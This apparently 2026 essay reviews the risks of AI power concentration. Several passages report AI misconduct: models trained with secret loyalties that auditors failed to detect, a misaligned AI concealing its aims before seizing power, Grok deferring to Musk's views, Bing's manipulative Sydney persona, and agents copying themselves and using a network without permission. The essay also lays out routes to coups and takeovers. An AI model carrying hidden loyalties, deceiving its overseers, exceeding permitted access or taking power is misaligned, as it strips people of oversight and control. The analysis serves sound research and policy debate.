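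Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times the computing capacity of the Chinese site, or about eight times if the site's capacity is at the top of the range. The gap in production is wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, mainly because US export controls deny it the best manufacturing equipment.

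China has plenty of electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, describe a vast expansion of its power supply that could help it narrow the gap with the US. Cheap power makes it easier to run less efficient chips, but it cannot make up for a shortage of Huawei chips.

Chinese companies have made up for much of their shortage of computing power by renting it abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) estimates that the foreign computing power they use remotely is equivalent to 1 million H100s this year and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This year's figure is already about 12 times the capacity of the Inner Mongolian site, so comparing single data centres makes China look weaker than it is. But renting leaves these companies dependent on foreign suppliers. Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*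 (2026) reports that in November the US government and AI companies moved to cut off rented chips, smuggled chips and distillation at the same time. Parekh, a commentator, estimates the US lead at nine months, up from between three and six. If AI progress sped up, a nine-month lead would equal a year and a half of progress at the old pace if the speed doubled, and seven and a half years if it rose tenfold.

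### Sabotage as a deterrent

A country that cannot catch up in AI might try to stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this threat already restrains the major powers. The paper calls the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project, by anything from a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. Rivals would have reason to do so whether they expected the state to lose control of its AI or to use it against them.

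Nuclear weapons limit what a country can achieve through economic size. A country with 90% of world output still could not conquer a nuclear-armed rival without risking its own cities. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish weapons that would give a state great advantages despite nuclear deterrence, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure, from a "strategic monopoly", which would cancel the deterrent. AI might do this by locating hidden submarines or making missile defence reliable. To keep mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) stable, they recommend that states spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and give rivals some view of what happens inside them.

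Critics dispute the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence is gradual, with no clear point at which a bid for dominance begins. METR had 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff and still could not say with much confidence how fast the company was progressing. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so it could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

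The threat also has to be believable. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it could build atomic bombs, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but neither attack happened. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A missile strike on Tennessee would be an attack on a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is easier to imagine, and because leads are so short, a three-month delay might be enough to erase one. But engineers can restart a training run from a saved copy, so the saboteur would have to succeed repeatedly while the leader improved its defences, probably with help from its own AI.

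The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, which is some reason to hope that the company or country leading in AI would also show restraint. But the United States had few bombs at first, and its leaders answered to voters and allies. A company or country with a much larger advantage might not hold back. At ten times the usual pace, four years of progress would take less than five months.

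### Agreement

The remaining option is to agree on limits, which some AI companies are discussing in public. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to promote loss as a shared measure of progress, knowing that competitors would learn from them. He proposes that each company commit not to cross certain levels until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He likes loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. A limit on loss would not cover reinforcement learning, so a company that reached it would have a reason to push that stage of training harder. The company could also use the wait to find better ways to train, then leap ahead when the limit was relaxed.

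So far, governments have only got as far as talks. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no mention of this in any written statement after the talks (2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of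 military SI*).

A channel for discussing incidents could be valuable because a government that suspects sabotage could ask about it before retaliating. But nothing announced so far affects how fast either country develops AI, and requiring a person to approve each attack would not change the size of a lead. Limits on the pace of development would require inspections, because satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. Even Epoch AI's careful estimate for the one in Inner Mongolia has a high end nearly four times its low end. The two sides also want different things from a deal. A slowdown helps the country that is behind on chips, but the country that is ahead gains much from one only if it fears losing control of its own AI or fears how the other side will react.

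### Countries with no frontier developer

Most countries are not competing for the lead in AI. In the growth calculation, a country with 3% of world output today, roughly the share of Britain or France, would have 0.4% after 14 years, even though it would be 50% richer. It would probably buy its best AI from abroad, on terms that the seller could change. It could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without further permission, but the best of these are some months behind the frontier. That lag is tolerable now, but if progress were ten times faster than usual, being six months behind would mean missing as much progress as five years brings at the usual pace.

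Few of these countries could credibly threaten sabotage, and a deal between the United States and China might suit both while leaving everyone else permanently behind. But some control things the leaders need. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on them. This gives them leverage but also attracts pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rising tensions over Taiwan could have extensive consequences, and they urge the United States to make more of its own chips. Each new American factory reduces the harm Taiwan could do by refusing to supply them. A country growing at 30% a year could probably replace most foreign suppliers within a decade. Supplier countries therefore have good reason to bargain for guaranteed access, or for a share in the leading companies, while the leaders still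 need them.

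## How a small group could take control

The country that leads in AI could itself fall under the control of a few people. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They are describing AI much stronger than the systems of 2025. It would outdo the best human experts at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, and control robots that replace soldiers. They don't estimate how many people would want to seize power. In the scenarios they find most plausible, someone starts out wanting a moderate amount of power and only later seeks more.

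### What a coup needs from people

Plotters overthrew governments more than 200 times between 1950 and 2010, sometimes with tiny forces. Davidson and colleagues cite coups by 60 soldiers in Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and by 10 in Ghana in 1981. A force that small can win only if the rest of the army stands aside, so plotters try to make it look as if they have already won. Mature democracies rarely have coups, partly because soldiers there expect one another to stay loyal to democratic institutions.

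One night in December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out. Crowds obstructed the troops, many soldiers moved slowly, and within three hours 190 members had met and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the quick vote partly to the soldiers' half-hearted performance.

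Robots that obeyed President Yoon would have acted without delay. A president with such a force would not have to persuade anyone to join him or owe anyone for their help. The leader of an ordinary coup depends on the officers who backed him, and they can demand a share of power or remove him. Davidson and colleagues point out that the leader of an AI-enabled coup could replace even his closest allies with machines. He would not need to automate the whole army first, since a few battalions have often been enough for a coup, but he would still have to persuade or frighten the remaining human units into staying out of it.

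### Machines loyal to one person

The simplest danger is an AI workforce that openly obeys whoever heads the institution, which Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty. This could happen without anyone plotting to seize power. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robot soldiers, and the head of state insists that they follow his orders because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to obey both him and the law, but nobody decides which takes priority if the two conflict.

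A rule against this is hard to write because leaders have legitimate authority, and an army that ignored its commander-in-chief would also be dangerous. Davidson and colleagues expect plenty of scrutiny of military AI and plenty of pressure to make it follow the law, but they worry that a war or an emergency would weaken both.

### Secret loyalties

An AI model could also secretly serve a person or group, which Kwon and colleagues (2026) call the principal in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that made the model. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that these loyalties vary in what activates them and in how much the model decides for itself. A model with a narrow loyalty takes one fixed action when it meets a trigger chosen in advance, while one with a broad loyalty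 constantly looks for chances to help its principal and works out how.

Researchers have already trained secret loyalties into open-weight models, and auditors who could only question the models failed to detect the loyalties. But the loyalties trained so far are narrow, and whether current methods can produce broad ones is an open question, according to the research agenda. A coup would probably need a loyalty that is close to broad, because nobody can foresee every situation a robot army will face.

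Kwon and colleagues also cite a widely used model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is presumably Grok 4. In July 2025, users caught it searching for the opinions of Elon Musk, who runs the company that makes it. The case doesn't meet Forethought's definition of a secret loyalty, which requires that somebody created the loyalty on purpose. Users also noticed quickly, because Grok displayed its searches. Still, the company had released the model without telling anyone that it would defer to Musk.

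Detecting a hidden objective in an AI model depends heavily on what investigators can access. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model did not. An army buying AI might also be limited to querying the model, especially if the seller refused to share its training data on grounds of security or trade secrecy.

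The loyalty could also originate long before the product. If AI systems do most of a company's research, its chief executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation would do the same to its successors. By the time an army tested its new robots, every system that had helped to design them might share the loyalty. This would work only if no human engineer noticed anything odd over several generations, which is implausible at today's AI companies but less so at one that has replaced most of its engineers.

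### Exclusive access

Even if no army used autonomous weapons, a few people could gain a large advantage by keeping the best AI to themselves. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to have computing power of about 10²³ operations a second by 2030, and they estimate the human brain's at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and 10 billion AI workers of human ability. Restrepo's higher estimates for the brain would give between 100,000 and 10 million, and even the low end would be more experts working day and night in secret than any plotter has ever had.

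Today many employees of an AI company can use its newest models, and the public gets them some months later. Access could narrow as models become more dangerous, because there are good reasons to keep a system that can design weapons away from most people. Chief executives and heads of state could demand an exemption. Automation would also replace the researchers who currently need access to do their jobs and who are the most likely to notice misuse.

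Davidson and colleagues expected the number of leading AI companies to shrink, either because costs would rise or because a government would merge the companies into one project, but this has not happened yet. They cite a hard science benchmark that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped as of April 2025, and the same three companies lead in December 2026.

Each of these dangers makes the others more likely. A chief executive whose AI staff answer only to him can have them build secret loyalties, and a secretly loyal model can give him its full ability while performing worse for everyone else. A president with the best AI adviser can ask it how to get loyal systems into the army. Davidson and colleagues describe several ways in which this could end in a coup:

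| Route to a coup | What has to be in place first | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI openly obeys one person | Widespread autonomous weapons | Head of state or senior commander |
| Military AI has a secret loyalty | Widespread autonomous weapons, designed with help from compromised AI | Head of an AI company |
| Someone hacks military AI | Widespread autonomous weapons and a large lead in hacking | A few people with exclusive access |
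| Someone secretly builds a new force | A large lead in weapons research, and automated factories | Head of state or head of an AI company |
| AI assists a conventional coup or the erosion of democracy | Better AI advice than opponents have | Head of government or senior officers |

The secret force seems the least likely of these for a company, because its government would probably notice the factories.

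### Erosion by an elected leader

An elected leader may be able to take control without a coup. In Venezuela, Hungary and Poland, governments weakened courts and other checks over several years, usually by steps that looked legal. Political scientists call this backsliding. Unlike the 2024 declaration of martial law in Seoul, it has no single night when everyone can see what is happening and knows where to gather. But it is slow and needs cooperation from party members, judges and officials, and voters can sometimes reverse it. Poland's ruling party lost its majority in the 2023 election and left office.

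AI could make democratic backsliding faster and harder to reverse. Davidson and colleagues are particularly concerned about institutions that check the government, such as electoral commissions, where a leader might replace independent staff with software he controls. A leader with the best AI could also get better advice than his opponents on legal loopholes, alliances and campaigning. In their scenario, his party wins landslides through perfectly judged messages and he eventually dissolves the legislature. The scenario assumes that AI can persuade voters on a scale nobody has shown. The simpler risk is that a leader loses an election but stays in power because he still controls the systems that the police, the army and the tax office run on.

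### Putting numbers on it

The coup report gives no overall probability. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post for Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and alignment succeeds. That threshold would include control by a group the size of China's Politburo, which had 24 members when the Communist Party chose it in 2022, but not by one the size of the party's Central Committee, which has about 200.

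Routes involving a head of government make up most of the 23%. The two most likely are an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI and the leader of a democracy allying with a top AI company. Routes in which company leaders act without a head of government add up to only about 8%, because a company's own government would probably notice the threat and could stop it. The emphasis is different in the coup report, where company leaders are the main suspects for secret loyalties.

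nonplus gives wide ranges around these figures, which combine overall gut estimates with the results of a simple model. The inputs to the model are also gut estimates, but of narrower questions. A model of this kind might divide a route into steps, such as a leader wanting to seize power, gaining control of the best AI and overcoming opposition, and multiply the chances of each. Narrower questions are easier to argue about, and the model can expose an overall guess that doesn't fit its parts. It can't make the inputs more accurate, though, and small errors multiply. If a route has five steps and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the route has a 17% chance. At 60% a step it has an 8% chance, and at 80% it has a 33% chance. Few people could say with confidence which of those three inputs is right for a single step, let alone for five.

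The 23% applies only if superintelligence arrives and alignment works. Suppose there is an 80% chance of superintelligence this century and, if it comes, a 70% chance that alignment works. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.23, or about 13%, plus any chance that someone seizes power with AI that is only partly reliable.

*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a post on LessWrong, gives a much higher estimate, a more than 50% chance that the present course leads by default to stable autocracy. But an autocracy can have thousands of people in its ruling class, so the two figures could both be right. The author's simulation suggests that this outcome can be prevented only until around 2027. The author expects to be wrong in specific ways and invites criticism of the assumptions.

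These numbers are reason enough to take the danger seriously, since even a few per cent would justify a great deal of effort, but they cannot settle a policy choice that depends on whether the figure is 10% or 30%. The division between routes is more useful because people can check the reason behind it against events. If governments prove slow or unwilling to restrain their AI companies, the 8% is too low.

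### Whether the machines would refuse

Companies already train models to turn down harmful requests, and they could train them to refuse any part in a coup. Every copy of a model would respond the same way, so a refusal by AI might be more effective than a mutiny, but the copies might also all obey. If each of 1,000 officers has a 5% chance of refusing an unlawful order, about 50 will refuse and others will hear of it. If 1,000 robots run the same model, and the model has a 5% chance of refusing, there is a 95% chance that none of them will refuse. A model also may not remember earlier orders as an officer would, so a leader could keep rewording an order until the model obeyed, unless someone else was watching the records.

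Yoon's martial law shows how hard it would be for a military AI to judge whether an order is legal. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law, but it also gives the Assembly the right to end it, and Yoon's decree banned the Assembly from meeting. A robot trained to obey both the law and the president would have had about an hour to decide whether the decree was legal, perhaps using information from the president's own office. The soldiers could stall until somebody else settled the legal question, and it might be wise to train military AI to do the same when an order would shut down a court or a parliament.

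Whether a model refuses to help also depends on which version the plotters have. Davidson and colleagues note that AI companies keep research versions of their models that have had little or no training to refuse. The most dangerous user may therefore be someone inside the company, or an official with the authority to ask for such a version.

### Whether a ruler could trust them

Someone plotting a coup with AI would have to consider whether the system would support him. He could test it in thousands of simulated coups, which he couldn't do with a general, but it might behave differently in a real one. Davidson and colleagues think that armies would probably deploy systems with no training about coups, so nobody could be sure in advance how they would behave. If the AI was misaligned and hiding it, a coup might succeed for a while before the AI took power for itself.

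The engineers who maintain a dictator's AI could also gain power over him. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) discusses an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier. Dictators have always had to choose between loyal subordinates and able ones, because a general good enough to win wars is also good enough to stage a coup. AI seems to offer them able subordinates with no ambitions of their own. But the engineers can decide which threats the ruler hears about, and he can't check their work. During a rebellion, they could delay warnings by a few hours. Gunitsky thinks the Russian government already understands this kind of dependence. When IT specialists began leaving the country in 2022, it offered them deferments from conscription and cheaper mortgages to stay.

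Officials may also resist automation before it is complete. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. This is encouraging, but the officials were protecting themselves rather than the public, and they were able to resist because they still had their jobs.

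These doubts would deter a cautious plotter more than a desperate one. A president who expects to go to prison when he leaves office might accept a large risk that his machines will fail. Gunitsky does not expect AI to operate without engineers in the foreseeable future, but he spoke to a prominent AI researcher who expects this to happen soon.

### Who would resist

*By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* gives the most pessimistic answer. It argues that whoever controls artificial superintelligence can defeat any opposition, so it makes no difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it first. For example, if the head of a government's training programme decided to seize power, the president could order the army to capture him, but the army would lose. The argument would hold if one person controlled a superintelligence far ahead of every other system and had time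 to turn it into weapons. It is much less clear that it would hold if several companies had models of similar strength, or if the lead lasted only a few months.

Governments evidently have faster tools than antitrust law for dealing with their own companies, which supports the low estimate for companies acting alone. Davidson and colleagues worry that a government would act too slowly, because antitrust cases take years and a company can legally hold a monopoly in the United States if it doesn't abuse it. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for every customer until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

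The same episode makes an alliance between a government and a company look more dangerous. A president who can shut down a company's best products overnight can offer to leave it alone in exchange for its help, and if he is the one seizing power, the company no longer faces its main obstacle. Resistance would then have to come from courts, legislators, the company's staff and rival companies. Rivals would have a strong motive to resist, since a company with a president's protection could destroy them, but the president would have the same power over them.

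A dictator who rents his AI from abroad would be easier to stop. The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents run half of its federal government's operations within two years, and Gunitsky notes that OpenAI and Oracle will operate the country's largest data centre. The United States could cut off such a government's access to AI. Nobody abroad could do this to a ruler of the United States or, probably, of China.

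Foreign governments rarely use force to reverse a coup, and attacking a nuclear power over one would be extremely dangerous. But they would have more at stake than usual if the coup took place in the country leading in AI. In the post announcing their report, Davidson and colleagues argue that such a coup might be the best first step for someone who wanted to take over the world. Rival states that believed this would have reason to help the coup's opponents, or to sabotage the coup leaders' data centres, while they still could.

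### People or machines

Davidson and colleagues consider AI-enabled coups about as important as a takeover by AI itself and much more neglected. In both cases, people build superhuman AI that seizes power, either for itself because it is misaligned or for the small group that controls it. Davidson has argued that one person taking over the world might be worse than AI doing so.

A human ruler would probably keep other people alive, because his family and friends would be among them and he would probably want an audience. A misaligned AI might have no use for people, and so little reason to leave them their land. If extinction is by far the worst outcome, rule by a few people is therefore better than rule by a misaligned AI.

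One argument that a human takeover could be worse than an AI takeover is that people who stage coups are more likely than most to be vengeful, cruel or fanatical. Many rulers have made people suffer on purpose. An AI that cared nothing for people would have no grudge against them, and an AI whose training went wrong in some ways might still have picked up some decent values. A human tyrant with perfectly obedient machines could also have them carry out the kinds of orders that human officials have sometimes refused.

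Rule by a few people seems likely to be better on average than rule by a misaligned AI, because a misaligned AI could have many aims that leave no room for humans, while even bad human rulers have usually wanted living subjects. But nobody has seen either outcome, and the worst human rulers might be worse than an indifferent AI. The comparison also leaves out how rulers might change over time. They might grow kinder once nobody threatened them, or lose interest in everyone else.

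Researchers can use the same tests to look for a model that secretly serves itself and one that secretly serves its maker, so much practical work doesn't depend on which danger is worse. The question matters when protecting against one danger increases the other. For example, a government could merge its country's AI companies into a single project to slow the race and improve safety, but whoever ran that project would have no domestic rival able to check its models. Someone who fears extinction above all might accept this, but someone who thinks a human dictator would be nearly as bad should want at least two projects.

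## How people could lose influence without anyone seizing power

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies, governments and individuals could hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until people could no longer steer the societies they live in. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked.

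People influence a society on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence it simply because it needs them, as a government needs taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed may do more for people than voting does, and that this is hard to notice because no society has ever managed without its people.

### How the economy, culture and the state respond to people

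In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and workers have received about 60% of output for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee on her way to work because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she can pay because an employer values her work. If AI did all these jobs, including hers, she would have no wages to give firms a reason to produce what she wants.

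Managers would also face pressure to hand decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers to AI, because a firm that has a person check each decision is slower than one that doesn't. Using AI instead of employees also avoids almost all payroll taxes, minimum wage requirements and safety rules. If young people give up learning such work, as Carvalho fears, even firms that prefer to employ people will find fewer of them to hire.

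Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for cases where people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose households do 70% of all spending and increase it by 5% a year, while businesses run by AI do the rest and increase theirs by 25% a year. After 20 years, households would buy more than two and a half times as much as before but account for only about 7% of spending.

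In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy. Entertainment might cost almost nothing while food and rent became unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal guess is a 50% chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. Extinction this way would require machines that can mine, build and repair everything they need without people, and people could lose political influence long before that.

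Culture has depended on people too, because ideas and customs spread only when people pass them on. An idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful it could become. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulates, an idea could spread without human believers. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, a post on LessWrong, compares such an idea to a virus that has adapted to one species and occasionally infects another, where nothing in its evolution limits the harm it does to the second species.

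Machines can carry a cultural pattern from one generation to the next, but people can still suppress one that they notice and dislike. An early example from Kulveit and colleagues is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, and AI companies now usually train their models not to behave this way.

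Human culture could also flourish while losing influence. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

The state depends on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, and automation could make it less dependent on them for all three. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI systems drafted and interpreted most legislation, the law could become too complicated for anyone to follow unaided. Citizens, and perhaps ministers, would then need an AI system to tell them what the rules were.

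### A budget that nobody decides

A national budget can show how a change in one of these systems spreads to the others. Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI system to draft its budget because the system forecasts revenue better than the ministry's economists and finishes in an afternoon. In the first year, officials check every line and change many of them. Most of their changes turn out to be mistakes, so by the fifth year they check only the totals, and the ministry has stopped replacing economists who retire.

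The ministry has told the system to raise as much revenue as possible over the long run without increasing tax rates. Most new revenue comes from AI companies, so the system moves money from technical colleges to power stations. The companies grow and automate more jobs, which makes the case for funding power stations even stronger the next year.

The companies spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising. Few newspapers still employ a reporter who can analyze a budget, so people ask an AI assistant whether the budget is good for them. It correctly answers that their monthly payment will rise by 6%. Soon, public debate is almost entirely about the size of the payment.

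An opposition member of parliament then proposes reopening the colleges. She needs an estimate of the cost, but parliament's budget office uses the same AI system as the ministry, and its estimate shows a large loss of revenue. She can't find economists who can produce a different one. Parliament can legally reject the draft budget but has no alternative, so it passes the budget, and the ministry takes the easy vote as a reason to check even less next year.

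*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which delegating decisions to machines weakens the skills people need to challenge those decisions, so they delegate more. The paper also cites selective public outrage as a cause, because such outrage makes human debate look like a waste of time.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which the market, the state and public opinion are supposed to correct one another can also spread harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both policy and attitudes to smoking. A remedy for one problem can also create another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages, but people then depend on the state when the state depends less on them.

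Still, some steps in the budget example look easy to prevent. For a tiny fraction of the budget, parliament could pay 50 economists to write a rival draft every year, using a different company's model and a goal voters had chosen. Parliament loses control permanently only if it lets every such safeguard lapse.

The decline in people's influence might not be smooth. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that these scenarios assume AI keeps advancing while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could cause a political crisis that halts the advance, or at least gets voters' attention.

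### Contented voters and a few oligarchs

Nobody in the budget example intends the outcome, but Rose Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours a future United States in which a few people gain from the public's loss of influence and try to maintain it. Elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates using AI systems from big technology companies, and the systems favour candidates who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who promises the most generous payments wins. Voters accept this because they are getting richer. A handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

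Hadshar thinks this is more likely than a government taking away the vote. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that almost nobody wants such a future, including many rich people who would lose influence. Hadshar answered that events might move too fast for institutions to respond, and that people might not understand what was happening. Voters worried about their incomes might campaign for larger payments and ignore checks on power that would matter only later. Others might be dating AI systems and care most about getting rights for them.

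The scenario underestimates how hard it is to control who gets on the ballot. American parties choose most of their candidates in primary elections, and primary voters have repeatedly rejected the party leadership's favourite. The companies would therefore have to influence millions of people. They might succeed if most people got their news through AI, but Qureshi pointed out that people already expect a company's chatbot to be biased about the company. Hadshar is more concerned about journalists and judges, who may have to rely on AI to keep up with events even if they don't trust it.

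### Firms run by AI

In Hadshar's scenario, the oligarchs at least control their companies. If AI systems ran companies, even the owners might have little say. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a legal form for such firms, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. People would own it and AI systems would manage it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The law would recognise its actions only if each had a secure digital certificate.

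The proposal is meant to solve an accountability problem. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and calls on systems from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of these systems had used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one was responsible. If they had all acted through A-corps, the certificate would lead investigators to a human owner.

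Arbel and colleagues also want AI systems to have something to lose. An A-corp that harms someone would pay damages out of money and computing power that its AI managers need for their own goals, so the managers would have a reason to be careful. A-corps that let unreliable agents waste their resources would go bankrupt. Those that survived would pursue a consistent set of goals, generally those of their AI managers.

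Human ownership of A-corps might not keep people in control. Suppose two equally large groups of A-corps earn 20% a year on their assets. The first group pays half its profits to its owners and grows by 10% a year, while the second pays out a tenth and grows by 18%. After 20 years, the second group would hold about four-fifths of their combined assets. Owners could insist on larger payouts, but those who did would own a shrinking share of the economy.

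Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting what AI systems may own, whereas Arbel and colleagues would put AI systems in control of property through A-corps, so that courts have something to take away. For the next few years A-corps seem the better idea, because AI agents already do business and the people they harm need somebody to sue. In the long run, damages deter only if courts and legislatures are still accountable to people, and wealthy A-corps would have reason to lobby both. Arbel and colleagues treat gradual disempowerment as an objection their plan must answer. A law that set a minimum payout and let owners dismiss AI managers could be part of the answer.

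### Whether advisers or voters would stop it

An aligned AI adviser that noticed people losing influence should tell them. That would help if they had simply failed to notice, but it would help less if competition were causing the loss. A finance minister's adviser might tell her that delegating decisions to AI is weakening parliament, and also that stopping would reduce growth by two percentage points while neighbouring countries carried on. She could believe both warnings and still change nothing. Advisers might help most by working out an agreement for all the countries to limit delegation together.

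Relying on an adviser can also reduce a person's power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a mathematical model of someone who keeps consulting an AI system. In simplified form, it measures her loss as

disempowerment = V(alone) − V(advised),

where V(alone) is what she could have achieved at the outset with no adviser, and V(advised) is what she can expect as the relationship continues. The model judges both by the goals she had at the outset. Under its assumptions, as the adviser's influence grows, she can secure less by ignoring it, even if she still wants the same things.

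Suppose a farmer could earn 100 using her own judgement. Ten years later she earns 120 with the adviser's help but could earn only 60 without it. The formula gives −20, which means she is better off. But what she can earn on her own has fallen by 40, so she would be in trouble if the company behind the adviser changed the adviser's instructions or raised its price. The model does not cover advisers that change what people want, which may be the greater danger.

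Voters could also reverse course. Australia's government abandoned Robodebt, its automated welfare scheme, and refunded the money it had collected after legal challenges. But Robodebt's victims knew that the government had wronged them, and its officials could still do the work themselves. Reversing course would be harder in the budget example, because voters see their payments rise every year and the people who knew how to write a budget have retired.

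Voters would therefore do better to act early. Hadshar suggests that AI may take over office work well before manual work, which could make human labour more valuable for a time and give people more bargaining power than they have now. They could use that power to strengthen institutions. *Building Political Superintelligence* shares the economist Lionel Page's hope that AI could give every citizen political expertise. That expertise would be most useful while politicians still had to please voters.

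### Choosing to hand over control

Some people would give up control deliberately. After moving to San Francisco, the writer Ruxandra Teslo found that many people in AI regarded rule by a benevolent machine as one of the better possible futures. An employee of a leading AI company told her he did not prefer such rule but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) warns that people would become "comfortably maintained inhabitants of a civilisation" whose direction they no longer decided.

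Teslo objects that most of humanity has not consented to a handover to AI, and that it is hard to see what democracy would mean under such a ruler. She also finds no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another. She does not predict that a handover will happen, but she wants people outside the industry to take the idea seriously. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports her informal estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Williams also reports that the general public strongly dislikes the idea.

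Amodei has also rejected it. *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that his 2024 essay raised, with much uncertainty, the possibility of an economy in which AI systems decide how to distribute resources to people. An AI that did this would have considerable power over them, even if nobody called it a ruler.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, argues for handing over control if people have built a godlike AI and are satisfied that it is fully aligned. He would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's, because human governments start wars and neglect the poor, and a wiser and kinder AI might do neither. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) dislikes the idea but says that, apart from not building superintelligence at all, every alternative he knows of is worse or would collapse.

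Parekh would prefer billions of AI systems working for the world's eight billion people, with no single AI in charge. This would avoid an all-powerful ruler but would not prevent gradual disempowerment. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition between many AI systems, each serving its own user, pushes people out of decisions.

People already delegate a great deal without becoming powerless. Many legislatures let a central bank set interest rates because they expect it to do this better than politicians would. Legislatures can still set the bank's goal, check whether inflation stays near the target and change the law if it doesn't. Delegating to AI on those terms would often be reasonable, and a country that refused would give up benefits.

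If people handed all power to an AI, they could no longer change the law. The outcome would then depend on checking beforehand that the AI was aligned, and auditors can miss hidden goals even in today's much weaker models. Even if people were certain that the AI was aligned, they would still disagree about whether having no say wronged them, just as they disagree about rule by a benevolent human.

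Keeping the right to take back control is safer, but the right is not enough by itself. In the budget example, parliament keeps the right but loses the ability to use it, because nobody has practised writing a budget for years.

### Measuring a gradual loss

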